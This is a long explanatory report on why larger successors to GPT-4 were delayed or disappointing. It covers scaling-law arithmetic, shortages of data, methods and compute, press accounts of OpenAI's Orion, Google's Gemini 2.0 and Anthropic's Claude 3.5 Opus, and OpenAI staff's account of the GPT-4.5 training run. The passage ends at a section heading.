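# Why successors to GPT-4 were delayed: data, algorithmic and compute limits in training larger AI models

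## What training a model larger than GPT-4 requires

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. Developers who later tried to train much larger models reported delays, disappointing gains, a shortage of good text, unstable training and scarce computing power. To judge how much each of these problems mattered, it helps to know how developers make such a model, how much more computing power and text a larger one needs, and how much improvement they could have expected.

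### How developers make a frontier model

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A model's size is its number of parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

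Most of the work traditionally goes into pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (often words or parts of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved those predictions. The loss measures the model's prediction error. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

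Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how the attempts score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores come from people's judgements of answers. This made GPT-4 more factual and better behaved but did little for its exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used around 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Anyone planning a successor to GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have thought first of a bigger pretraining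 run.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once. Researchers therefore can't try several versions at full size and keep the best. Before the full run, they train many small models, measure how the loss falls as the models grow, and extrapolate with a fitted formula called a scaling law. OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately, shortly after the run began, from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its computing.

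After training, the developer serves the model, which means running it for users. Each token the model reads or writes requires computation in proportion to the model's size, so a larger model costs more to run for as long as the product exists.

### Compute, parameters and tokens

Two numbers are enough to estimate the arithmetic in a pretraining run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections afterwards costs about twice as much again. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

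C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N counts only those. "Training compute" covers only the final run, not the experiments before it.

OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or the make-up of its data. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), based on the hardware and the length of the run, and marks the estimate as low-precision. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause would need more than 600 years to do 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand such machines, sharing the work perfectly, would need 23 days. Real runs take longer because a good part of the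 chips' capacity goes unused.

For a given compute budget, the formula fixes the product of N and D but not how to divide the budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

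Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice to favour size largely to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule and one training length for all their models. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point, so training on fewer tokens looked less effective than it was. To test their own answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly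 every test. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual shorthand for a "compute-optimal" model, meaning one that reaches the lowest loss for its compute.

At 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 120N². For illustration, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, gives about 0.4 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute gives 1.3 trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens, and a hundred times gives 4 trillion parameters and 82 trillion tokens. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole GPT number, as Epoch AI notes, and OpenAI staff described the same convention in a discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*. By that convention, a "GPT-5" run would keep the 10,000 ideal machines busy for over six years, so a developer would need far more machines, as well as ten times as much text.

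None of this reveals GPT-4's actual design, and many developers deliberately depart from the ratio. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists values from about 1 token per parameter for Gopher to about 1,875 for the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained by Meta on 15 trillion tokens. Training a small model on so much text uses more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but the model is cheaper to serve. In another illustrative calculation, a model trained with ten times GPT-4's estimated compute at 100 tokens per parameter would have under 0.6 trillion parameters instead of 1.3 trillion, but would need 58 trillion tokens of text instead of 26 trillion.

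### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself. With their constants at full precision it reads:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

The first number is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training data. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where one per cent more parameters would reduce it exactly as much as one per cent more tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same whatever the budget. This is why a single ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, could serve as a rule.

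The constants themselves turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor and a steeper data term:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team confirmed that their original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The old constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which is inconsistent with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself, while the new ones imply about 20.

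Both versions give similar estimates of the gain from a larger training run. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas at 20 tokens per parameter, starting from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They illustrate the formulas and are not forecasts for a real model.

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Size penalty (original) | Data penalty (original) | Predicted loss (original) | Predicted loss (refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
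| 1× | 0.047 | 0.086 | 1.826 | 1.901 |
| 10× | 0.032 | 0.062 | 1.787 | 1.873 |
| 100× | 0.021 | 0.045 | 1.760 | 1.854 |

Ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.04 with the original constants and 0.03 with the refitted ones, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by less. A fall in loss from 1.826 to 1.787 means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token rises from 16.1% to 16.7%, which seems a small gain for ten times the compute.

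The extrapolation is also long. In the experiments where Hoffmann and colleagues held compute fixed and varied model size, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 is nearly 7,000 times larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to runs in the same data that used less compute, then used it to predict runs that used more. The predictions were poor, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. The formula also assumes that every token is new, and it fits badly when a developer trains on the same limited text many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in its experiments that the penalty for having too little text grew with model size, whereas the formula treats it as constant. I would trust the table for the rough size of the steps, but not for the third decimal.

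A fall of 0.04 in the loss can still matter. No amount of training can remove most of the loss, and ten times the compute removes about 30% of the rest with the original constants and a third with the refitted ones. The loss is also an average, so a small change in it can hide large changes on particular tokens. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose losses differed by only 0.03. On 6.6% of the test tokens, the better version's loss was lower by at least one unit, which means it gave the right token at least 2.7 times the probability. On 5.4%, its loss was higher by at least one unit. As an illustration, if the whole fall of 0.04 came from one token in a hundred, the model's chance of getting such a token right could go from 1% to about 50%. Users will notice that change if those tokens decide whether a proof or a program works.

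The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is lower than Gopher's by about 0.05 with the original constants and 0.03 with the refitted ones (arithmetic), roughly the same as the drop from a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of harder tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and the way they cut text into tokens, so the better split between model size and data may not explain all of the improvement.

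Turning a predicted loss into a forecast of usefulness is much harder. OpenAI managed it in part for GPT-4, with predictions of how often the model would solve short programming problems. But the researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than they had predicted on the easiest group. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, one of several on which larger models had tended to do worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 on the company's own test data, that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. (That figure is not comparable with the 1.83 in the table, because the test text is different: Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a snapshot of company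 code.)

In his list of the measure's weaknesses, reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki adds that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that working through intermediate steps before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss at all. He also expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in capability as the loss nears its minimum. He may be right, but a developer deciding in 2023 whether to pay for a run ten times the size of GPT-4's could not have relied on this.

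### Three bottlenecks

The formula shows the data bottleneck most clearly. A compute-optimal run needs about 3.2 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if their quality stayed high. A developer who runs short of text can repeat it, buy more, or generate more with a model, but each option has drawbacks.

Training methods become a bottleneck when they fail or stop helping at larger scale. The loss formula assumes a training recipe that works equally well at every size. But a setting that is harmless in a small model may make a large run unstable, and a technique that improved every small model may not help the large one. The developer discovers this partway through the large run, when it can't afford another. Post-training is also harder with a larger model because it requires extensive testing, which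 takes more time and compute as models grow. Epoch AI lists this testing, along with a shortage of suitable training tasks, among the limits on how much OpenAI could scale up post-training.

The remaining bottleneck is usable compute. Chips count towards a large training run only if the developer can power them, connect them, keep them working together for months, and spare them from other jobs, such as running experiments and serving customers of its existing model. A company can own many chips and still lack enough in one place for a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's.

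Developers can ease one of these shortages by making another worse. Training a smaller model for longer reduces the compute needed to serve it but uses more text. Text written by a model can replace some human text in training, but generating it takes compute. A developer that reports a shortage of one resource may be short of it only because it chose to save another.

### Four meanings of "delay"

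People who call a model delayed may mean any of four things:

- The run started late, because the data, the chips or convincing results from small experiments were not ready.
- The run started on time but took too long, for instance because hardware kept failing or the loss became unstable and engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy.
- The run finished, and the developer judged the model too weak to release, or too weak to carry the name planned for it.
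- The model was good enough, and the developer held it back for some other reason, such as safety tests, the cost of serving it or the timing of another product.

Only a model that finished training and disappointed provides much evidence about whether larger training runs had stopped yielding worthwhile improvements. A late start may mean only that the data center lacked electricity. The same bottleneck can also cause either problem. A shortage of good text, for example, can delay the start while the developer looks for more, or it can go unnoticed until training ends and the model is barely better than the last one despite costing ten times as much.

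All four look the same from outside, since the public sees only that no model has appeared. Often there is no public schedule to compare with. Epoch AI recalls that many people expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but a model can arrive later than outsiders expected without being behind its developer's plan.

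## Press reports of delayed models, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders learn of missed schedules mostly from employees who talk to reporters anonymously. In November and December 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal published such accounts about Orion, the model OpenAI was building to succeed GPT-4. The Information and Bloomberg also reported disappointment at Google, and Bloomberg reported it at Anthropic too.

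### OpenAI's Orion

In early November, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, were the first to report that the models behind products such as ChatGPT were improving more slowly than before. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes them at length. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected Orion, then still in training, to be significantly better than the previous year's flagship model. Employees who later used or tested Orion found it better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion did better on language tasks, but one employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding.

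The reporters' sources partly blamed the data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, which summarises the article, OpenAI had already used most publicly available text and had set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder in response. Some of Orion's training data was synthetic, written by GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. One employee saw a risk that Orion would resemble these older models in some respects. Orion also looked likely to cost more to run than its predecessors.

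Orion reportedly reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training (Dataconomy, 2024) or after a quarter of it (*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*). Either figure would be roughly on course for a run with ten times GPT-4's estimated compute. Under the scaling law in the previous section, such a run at 20 tokens per parameter would match GPT-4's loss after 18% of its tokens with the original constants, and after 13% with the refitted ones. A real model would match it somewhat later, because the developer would not yet have lowered its learning rate far. The larger run's whole advantage comes after that point, whereas Dataconomy inferred that the other 80% of Orion's training would add little, because models improve fastest early on. OpenAI had not published Orion's compute, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration, and nobody said which tests the comparison with GPT-4 used.

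A few days later Bloomberg reported from its own sources, in an article NDTV republished, that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September. Two people said the model hadn't performed as well as the company wanted. In late summer it was still doing poorly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on, which two people attributed partly to a lack of code to train on. Post-training had gone on for months. One person said Orion still fell short of what OpenAI would want to release, and that the company was unlikely to launch it before early 2025.

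*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), published in The Wall Street Journal on 20 December, gave the most detailed account. Seetharaman's sources said that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the new model, Orion, around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, but new problems arose each time and the results fell short of the researchers' hopes. At best, the sources said, Orion performed better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

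According to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, six months of training can cost roughly half a billion dollars, based on public and private estimates of various parts of the process. This is an estimate of what a run of that length might cost, and OpenAI's actual bill may have been quite different. An editor's insertion in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* less carefully states that each of these runs cost half a billion dollars, and readers of the original article could easily come away with the same impression.

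*OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing* (Griffin, 2025) reproduces much of Seetharaman's article, including its history of the project, with alterations. In mid-2023 OpenAI started a training run that also tested a new design for Orion. The run was so slow that a full-size version seemed likely to take an extremely long time and be correspondingly expensive. The researchers adjusted the design and concluded that they needed more varied, high-quality data than the public internet could supply.

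In early 2024, OpenAI's researchers did a few smaller training runs to build confidence, and in May they began another large one, which they expected to last through November. During that run they discovered that the data was less varied than they had thought, a problem they had not seen in the smaller runs. OpenAI had already spent too much time and money to start over, so the researchers hurried to find a wider range of data and added it while the run continued. When Seetharaman wrote, it was unclear whether this had helped.

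If the account is right, the smaller runs may simply have used too little text for a narrow mixture to do visible harm.

OpenAI addressed the shortage partly by creating new data. It hired people, including software engineers and mathematicians, to write new code and solve problems for Orion to learn from, and to explain how they did it. It also worked with experts in subjects such as theoretical physics, and generated more text with o1. People could not have written enough to make up the shortage by volume. In the Journal's example, a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, they would need 150 days. GPT-4's training data was an estimated 13 trillion tokens, according to the article, and the same thousand people would need more than 50 years to write one per cent of that. Paying experts makes sense only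 if a small amount of their work teaches the model a great deal, such as how to approach a hard problem.

While Orion stalled, its researchers also had to fight for computing resources with other OpenAI teams, which were building Sora, a video generator, and slimmed-down versions of GPT-4. Altman came close to confirming this in an online question session quoted by Bloomberg, where he wrote that OpenAI could not release as many things in parallel as it would like and faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about how to use its computing power.

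Orion was therefore late in several of the senses described in the previous section. The test run in 2023 took too long, the large run in 2024 waited for better data, and the finished model was too weak for the name OpenAI had planned for it, GPT-5. According to Seetharaman's article, OpenAI had no set criteria for what counted as GPT-5, and executives decided largely on gut feeling.

OpenAI declined to comment on the November reports, though Altman posted "There is no wall" the same week. In February 2025 he announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5, the company's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning. In *The $19.6 billion pivot*, Kahn (2025) reports that two former employees said Orion was originally supposed to be GPT-5. When Kahn asked whether OpenAI was admitting that it could not produce a GPT model good enough for that name, a spokesperson said only that the company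 remained focused on improving both its GPT and reasoning models. GPT-4.5 came out at the end of February. According to Fortune (2025), some disappointed users posted relatively weak test results for it on social media.

### Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

Google's next Gemini model disappointed some of the people working on it, but it was not late. Victor reported in *Following OpenAI, Google Changes Tack to Overcome AI Slowdown* that Google was struggling to improve Gemini as quickly as it had the year before. Three people told Bloomberg that the coming version was not meeting internal expectations. According to The Decoder's *Google's rumored Gemini 2.0 launch in December could support LLM stagnation thesis*, The Verge heard something similar about Gemini 2.0, and also heard that Google planned to launch it in December. The sources gave no cause as specific as those given for Orion. *Next-Gen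 Models Show Limited Gains* reports that the gains were smaller than hoped even though Google had used more data and computing power, and that synthetic data had disappointed in pretraining.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Bloomberg it was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini". The day after Bloomberg's article, an experimental Gemini model reached the top of a closely watched public ranking, as Platformer noted. Google then launched Gemini 2.0 in December, as The Verge had predicted. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) presents the first release, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a fast "workhorse" model. The launch shows that a company can be disappointed with a model and still meet its schedule, but it does not refute the earlier reports, because a fast model arriving on time is weak evidence about how Google's largest runs had gone.

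Anthropic's case is closer to Orion's. In March 2024 the company released three models, of which Claude 3 Opus was the most powerful. Over the following months it updated the other two but not Opus. By October, observers had noticed that Anthropic had removed statements from its website that a 3.5 Opus was "coming soon" and would arrive later that year. Two people told Bloomberg that development had run into difficulties. One of them said that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the old Opus, but by less than it should have been, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

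An Anthropic spokesperson said the website had changed because of a marketing decision to show only models already available and tested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a podcast that Anthropic still planned to release 3.5 Opus, but repeatedly declined to commit to a timetable. The Decoder reported a rumour that Anthropic had stopped work on the model and had instead released an improved version of Sonnet, its mid-sized model. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer at once or reason first.

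If Bloomberg's source was right, Anthropic finished the training run and the model improved on its predecessor, but not by enough to justify its cost. A company that can get most of the benefit from a smaller model has little reason to serve a much larger one. Anthropic could have decided against serving the larger model even if its scaling laws had predicted the model's loss perfectly.

### GPT-5 and the return of pretraining

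OpenAI still needed a GPT-5 after GPT-4.5, and Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in The Information in 2025 that part of the trouble this time was in post-training. In December 2024 OpenAI had published impressive test results for a new reasoning model. When researchers turned it into o3, a version that could chat with customers, the gains largely vanished, according to two people involved in the work. The Decoder's summary of the article, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, cites as support the public ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles on which the released o3 scored lower than the version OpenAI had tested internally.

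The sources also gave a new explanation for Orion. Changes to pretraining that worked on smaller models stopped working as the models grew, and high-quality web data was running out. They said that in June 2025 OpenAI still had no model in development that it considered good enough to call GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August as a system combining its GPT models with its reasoning models. The sources had expected a modest improvement, much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

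When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman told OpenAI's researchers to prepare for "rough vibes". Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*, attributes Gemini 3's quality to improvements in pretraining and adds that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining. Outsiders can't easily check what made Gemini 3 good. But if Palazzolo is right, Google, which reporters had described in 2024 as failing to get more out of its models, did so a year later largely through pretraining, which had supposedly stopped producing gains. That would suggest that at least part of OpenAI's trouble lay in its own methods, and that the whole industry had not reached a limit. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, reported that Altman later told staff that OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model,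 codenamed Spud.

| Model | Causes that sources gave | Kind of delay | Company's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | Too little varied data and code; slow first run; pretraining changes that failed at large scale; competition for chips | Slow test run, late start, result too weak for the planned name | Declined to comment; Altman denied that there was a "wall" | Released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 |
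| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | Smaller gains than hoped despite more data and compute | None: disappointing but on time | "Pleased with the progress" | First version released in December 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | Gains too small for its size and cost | Training finished, release postponed | Still planned, without a date | Claude 3.7 Sonnet released in February 2025 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Reasoning gains lost in the chat version; pretraining trouble | No candidate good enough for the name by June 2025 | Would share more "when we're ready" | Released in August 2025 |

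The table leaves out Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Avocado, which reporters also described as delayed, and OpenAI's later pretraining projects, Shallotpeat and Garlic.

### How reliable the reports are

Later events supported the reporters' sources on the points that can be checked. Bloomberg's source expected Orion in early 2025 at the soonest, and OpenAI released it that February as GPT-4.5. Altman confirmed that the two were the same model. The Information's sources said that Orion might cost more to run than earlier models, and GPT-4.5 was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The sources evidently knew the projects, so there is little reason to doubt their reports that a model disappointed its makers. Their explanations are much harder to check, because no later event confirmed or refuted them.

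Press accounts of Arrakis, an earlier OpenAI project, explain its failure differently. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, 2023) reported that OpenAI's engineers began work on the model in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run and to show Microsoft how quickly the company could produce successive large models. The model was less efficient than expected, and OpenAI dropped it by the middle of 2023, according to the summary in Fortune (2023). Seetharaman's article a year later described Arrakis as the slow run of mid-2023 that tested a design for Orion. Both accounts may be true, since a larger model would need a more efficient design, but they would give readers different impressions of whether OpenAI had failed to save money or to build GPT-5.

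The reports also give different dates for Orion's training. Bloomberg reported that an initial round of training ended in September 2024, while Seetharaman wrote that researchers expected the run that began in May to last through November. Perhaps Bloomberg's sources meant only pretraining and Seetharaman's included later stages, or perhaps OpenAI cut the run short. Cutting it short could help explain the weak result, but the reports don't show whether OpenAI did so.

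All of these accounts compare a model with what someone expected of it, but the expectations differ. The Information's sources compared Orion's improvement with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg's sources compared it with the improvement from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4, and measured Orion against OpenAI's existing models. Those models had improved since GPT-4 came out, and each such update makes the next major release look like a smaller improvement.

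Orion could have performed as its scaling law predicted and still disappointed people who expected a GPT-5, because its training run may have been too small. OpenAI's numbering implied that a GPT-5 would use a hundred times GPT-4's compute. If Orion used only ten times as much, the formulas in the previous section predict about 60% of the fall in loss expected of a GPT-5.

Microsoft expected a model by mid-2024, but in May 2024 OpenAI began a training run that it expected to continue into November, so by then it was no longer planning a mid-year release. Missing Microsoft's date is therefore little evidence that the run itself was behind schedule.

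The causes are also hard to separate. Sources blamed Orion's weakness on a shortage of text in general, too little code, too narrow a mixture, synthetic data and pretraining changes that did not carry over to large models. Any of these could produce a model that writes better than GPT-4 but codes no better. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to repeat the run with one thing changed, which would have taken months of computing time, its scarcest resource. Its own researchers may not have known which cause was responsible. Seetharaman also mentions that more than two dozen executives, researchers and long-serving employees left OpenAI in 2024, but it is not known how much that slowed the work.

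The volume of coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is, because Dataconomy, TechRadar, TechSpot, PYMNTS, Slashdot and The Decoder mostly retold the same few articles. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* repeats The Information's point about a "dwindling supply of high-quality text and other data", and TechSpot repeats the Journal's points about the slow first run and the need for more varied data, so neither adds independent evidence. The two former employees Kahn interviewed himself do add evidence, but only about what OpenAI had meant to call the model. Some coverage also presents old news as current. Griffin's version, dated 27 May 2025, three months after Orion's release as GPT-4.5, still calls it unclear whether the project will work.

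Finally, the press is more likely to report trouble than success, because an employee has little reason to call a reporter about a run that ends on time with the expected loss. Employees who do call may have left on bad terms, or may work for a team that lost its chips to the project they are describing. Executives, in turn, have an interest in saying that all is well. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars when Amodei defended scaling on the podcast. The reports are good evidence that several large models disappointed their developers, but they can't be used to estimate what share of large runs went wrong, because nobody was counting the successful ones.

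## What developers have said on the record

In April 2025, six weeks after releasing Orion as GPT-4.5, OpenAI published a recorded discussion, "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", in which Sam Altman questioned three people who had built the model. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, was responsible for the machines and networks. Daniel Selsam worked on getting models to learn more from limited data. Unlike the reporters' sources, they spoke under their own names and described the run in some technical detail, but they worked for the company that was selling the model.

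### Two years of work on GPT-4.5

The project began in about spring 2023, when OpenAI knew it would soon have a large new cluster, a group of connected machines that can train one model together. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes one speaker as recalling that the team worked for about a year before starting the training run. The run would therefore have started in roughly spring 2024, which fits Seetharaman's report of a large run beginning in May.

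It also fits what Altman was saying publicly. According to Thompson (2024), who collects dated statements about OpenAI's models, Altman told the US Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. In June he told a conference that the company was "certainly not close" to starting. Many outsiders believed otherwise. Morgan Stanley wrote in a February 2023 research note that GPT-5 was already training on about 25,000 chips, and in March a start-up founder posted that training would finish that December. Anyone who believed these claims would have thought GPT-5 was badly late by early 2024, when OpenAI had not yet begun its main training run.

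The team spent part of the preparatory year testing parts of the plan in "de-risking" runs, some of them very large, to find problems early. The machine-learning and systems teams also began designing the model together six to nine months ahead, so that it would suit the machines. For example, if the links between machines are slow, designers can choose a model that exchanges less data.

Some of what reporters heard may have been about these trial runs. An employee who watched a slow test run in mid-2023 could describe it as a failed attempt at GPT-5, while the engineers in charge would say that the test had done its job. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a similar answer on the day GPT-4.5 came out. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, he did not deny the stops and restarts, but said that OpenAI often stops a run, examines it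 and restarts it, and had done the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

OpenAI aimed to make GPT-4.5 ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. By its convention, a hundredfold increase raises the GPT number by one, so a tenfold increase raises it by half. Chen told Kantrowitz that the forecast behind the name included both extra compute and efficiency gains, which researchers together call effective compute. Five times the compute, used twice as efficiently, would count as a tenfold increase, so the target does not show how much compute the training run used.

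If the team aimed for a tenfold increase from the beginning, Orion would not have qualified as GPT-5 under OpenAI's own naming convention. Yet two former employees told Kahn that it was originally meant to be GPT-5. OpenAI may have lowered its target during the project, and people describing the work afterward may have misremembered the lower target as the original one. Alternatively, staff may have used the name loosely.

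### Starting before everything worked

Tootoonchian said that his team almost always starts a run "with a lot of unresolved issues". The team fixes what it must beforehand and the rest during the run, because waiting would leave an expensive new cluster idle.

No single cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to train the model across several. In ordinary pretraining, each machine processes part of a batch of text, and the machines then combine their results to update the parameters before any of them moves on. One broken machine or slow link can delay all the others, and links between clusters are generally slower than links inside one. Tootoonchian said OpenAI could not have used the same software as for GPT-4. It had to change how it managed the run's state, meaning the parameters and other numbers the machines need to continue.

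The speakers also said that the hardware at first failed more often, and in more ways, than they had seen at smaller scale. They said the failure rate dropped sharply as the team came to understand the new machines. A schedule based on the later rate would have been too optimistic about the first weeks.

At one point the team's status tracker showed a projected run time of something like two years. The speaker who recalled this was talking loosely, but even a rough figure that size means the run began far too slowly to be practical. Performance jumped after the engineers resolved a few of the main problems, the projected finish moved to a reasonable date, and the team's mood improved. Changes to the machine-learning side during the run also helped more than the team had expected.

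OpenAI's staff confirmed one kind of delay reported in the press, a training run that was too slow, and said they had largely fixed it. They confirmed less about the quality of the resulting model. One speaker said the team had been surprised by how differently the things it was working on scaled. This resembles the claim by The Information's sources that some pretraining changes worked on small models but not on large ones, though the speaker named no change that had failed.

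GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and, in one speaker's words, "almost all of OpenAI's effort". Retraining a model like GPT-4 would by then have taken far fewer people, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. If so, much of the labour goes into doing something for the first time, and training at the same scale should be easier for the next developer, or for OpenAI if it does so again.

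### The torch.sum bug

During the run, the software kept crashing, perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. A team can tolerate this by restarting from a saved copy each time. Tootoonchian said that crashes this rare were very easy to dismiss, but that his team made a point of not giving up on them.

Some calculations also gave wrong results, and the symptoms seemed unrelated. Several engineers pursued different theories. OpenAI had built monitoring systems to help them distinguish hardware faults from corrupted data or bugs in their own code, but these did not identify the cause. At one point the group voted on the most likely cause, and the actual cause got the fewest votes.

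The fault was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers. It belongs to PyTorch, a free software library that much of the AI industry uses, so the engineers had good reason to suspect almost anything else first. OpenAI ran most of its calculations with specially written routines and used PyTorch's own functions only for minor ones. An engineer reading the code noticed that OpenAI's run used a code path that most programs probably never reach. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an anonymous summary of the discussion, certain infrequent patterns in the data made the function access memory it should not have on that path. Such an access can do different damage each time, which would explain why one fault looked like several.

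The engineer found the faulty line and the team shipped a fix. All the outstanding bugs with their seemingly distinct symptoms went away.

Small trial runs don't catch such faults because they use too few chips. If a fault strikes any given chip once in a thousand days, it would occur about once in a hundred days in a test on ten chips, which would probably end first. In a run on 100,000 chips, it would occur a hundred times a day. A developer with a perfect scaling law and plenty of text could still lose weeks to a mistake in an addition function. The speakers didn't say how much time they lost to this one.

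Engineers also lose time investigating problems that don't exist. One speaker compared watching a training run's noisy measurements to reading tea leaves. Another estimated that about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless.

### From a shortage of compute to a shortage of data

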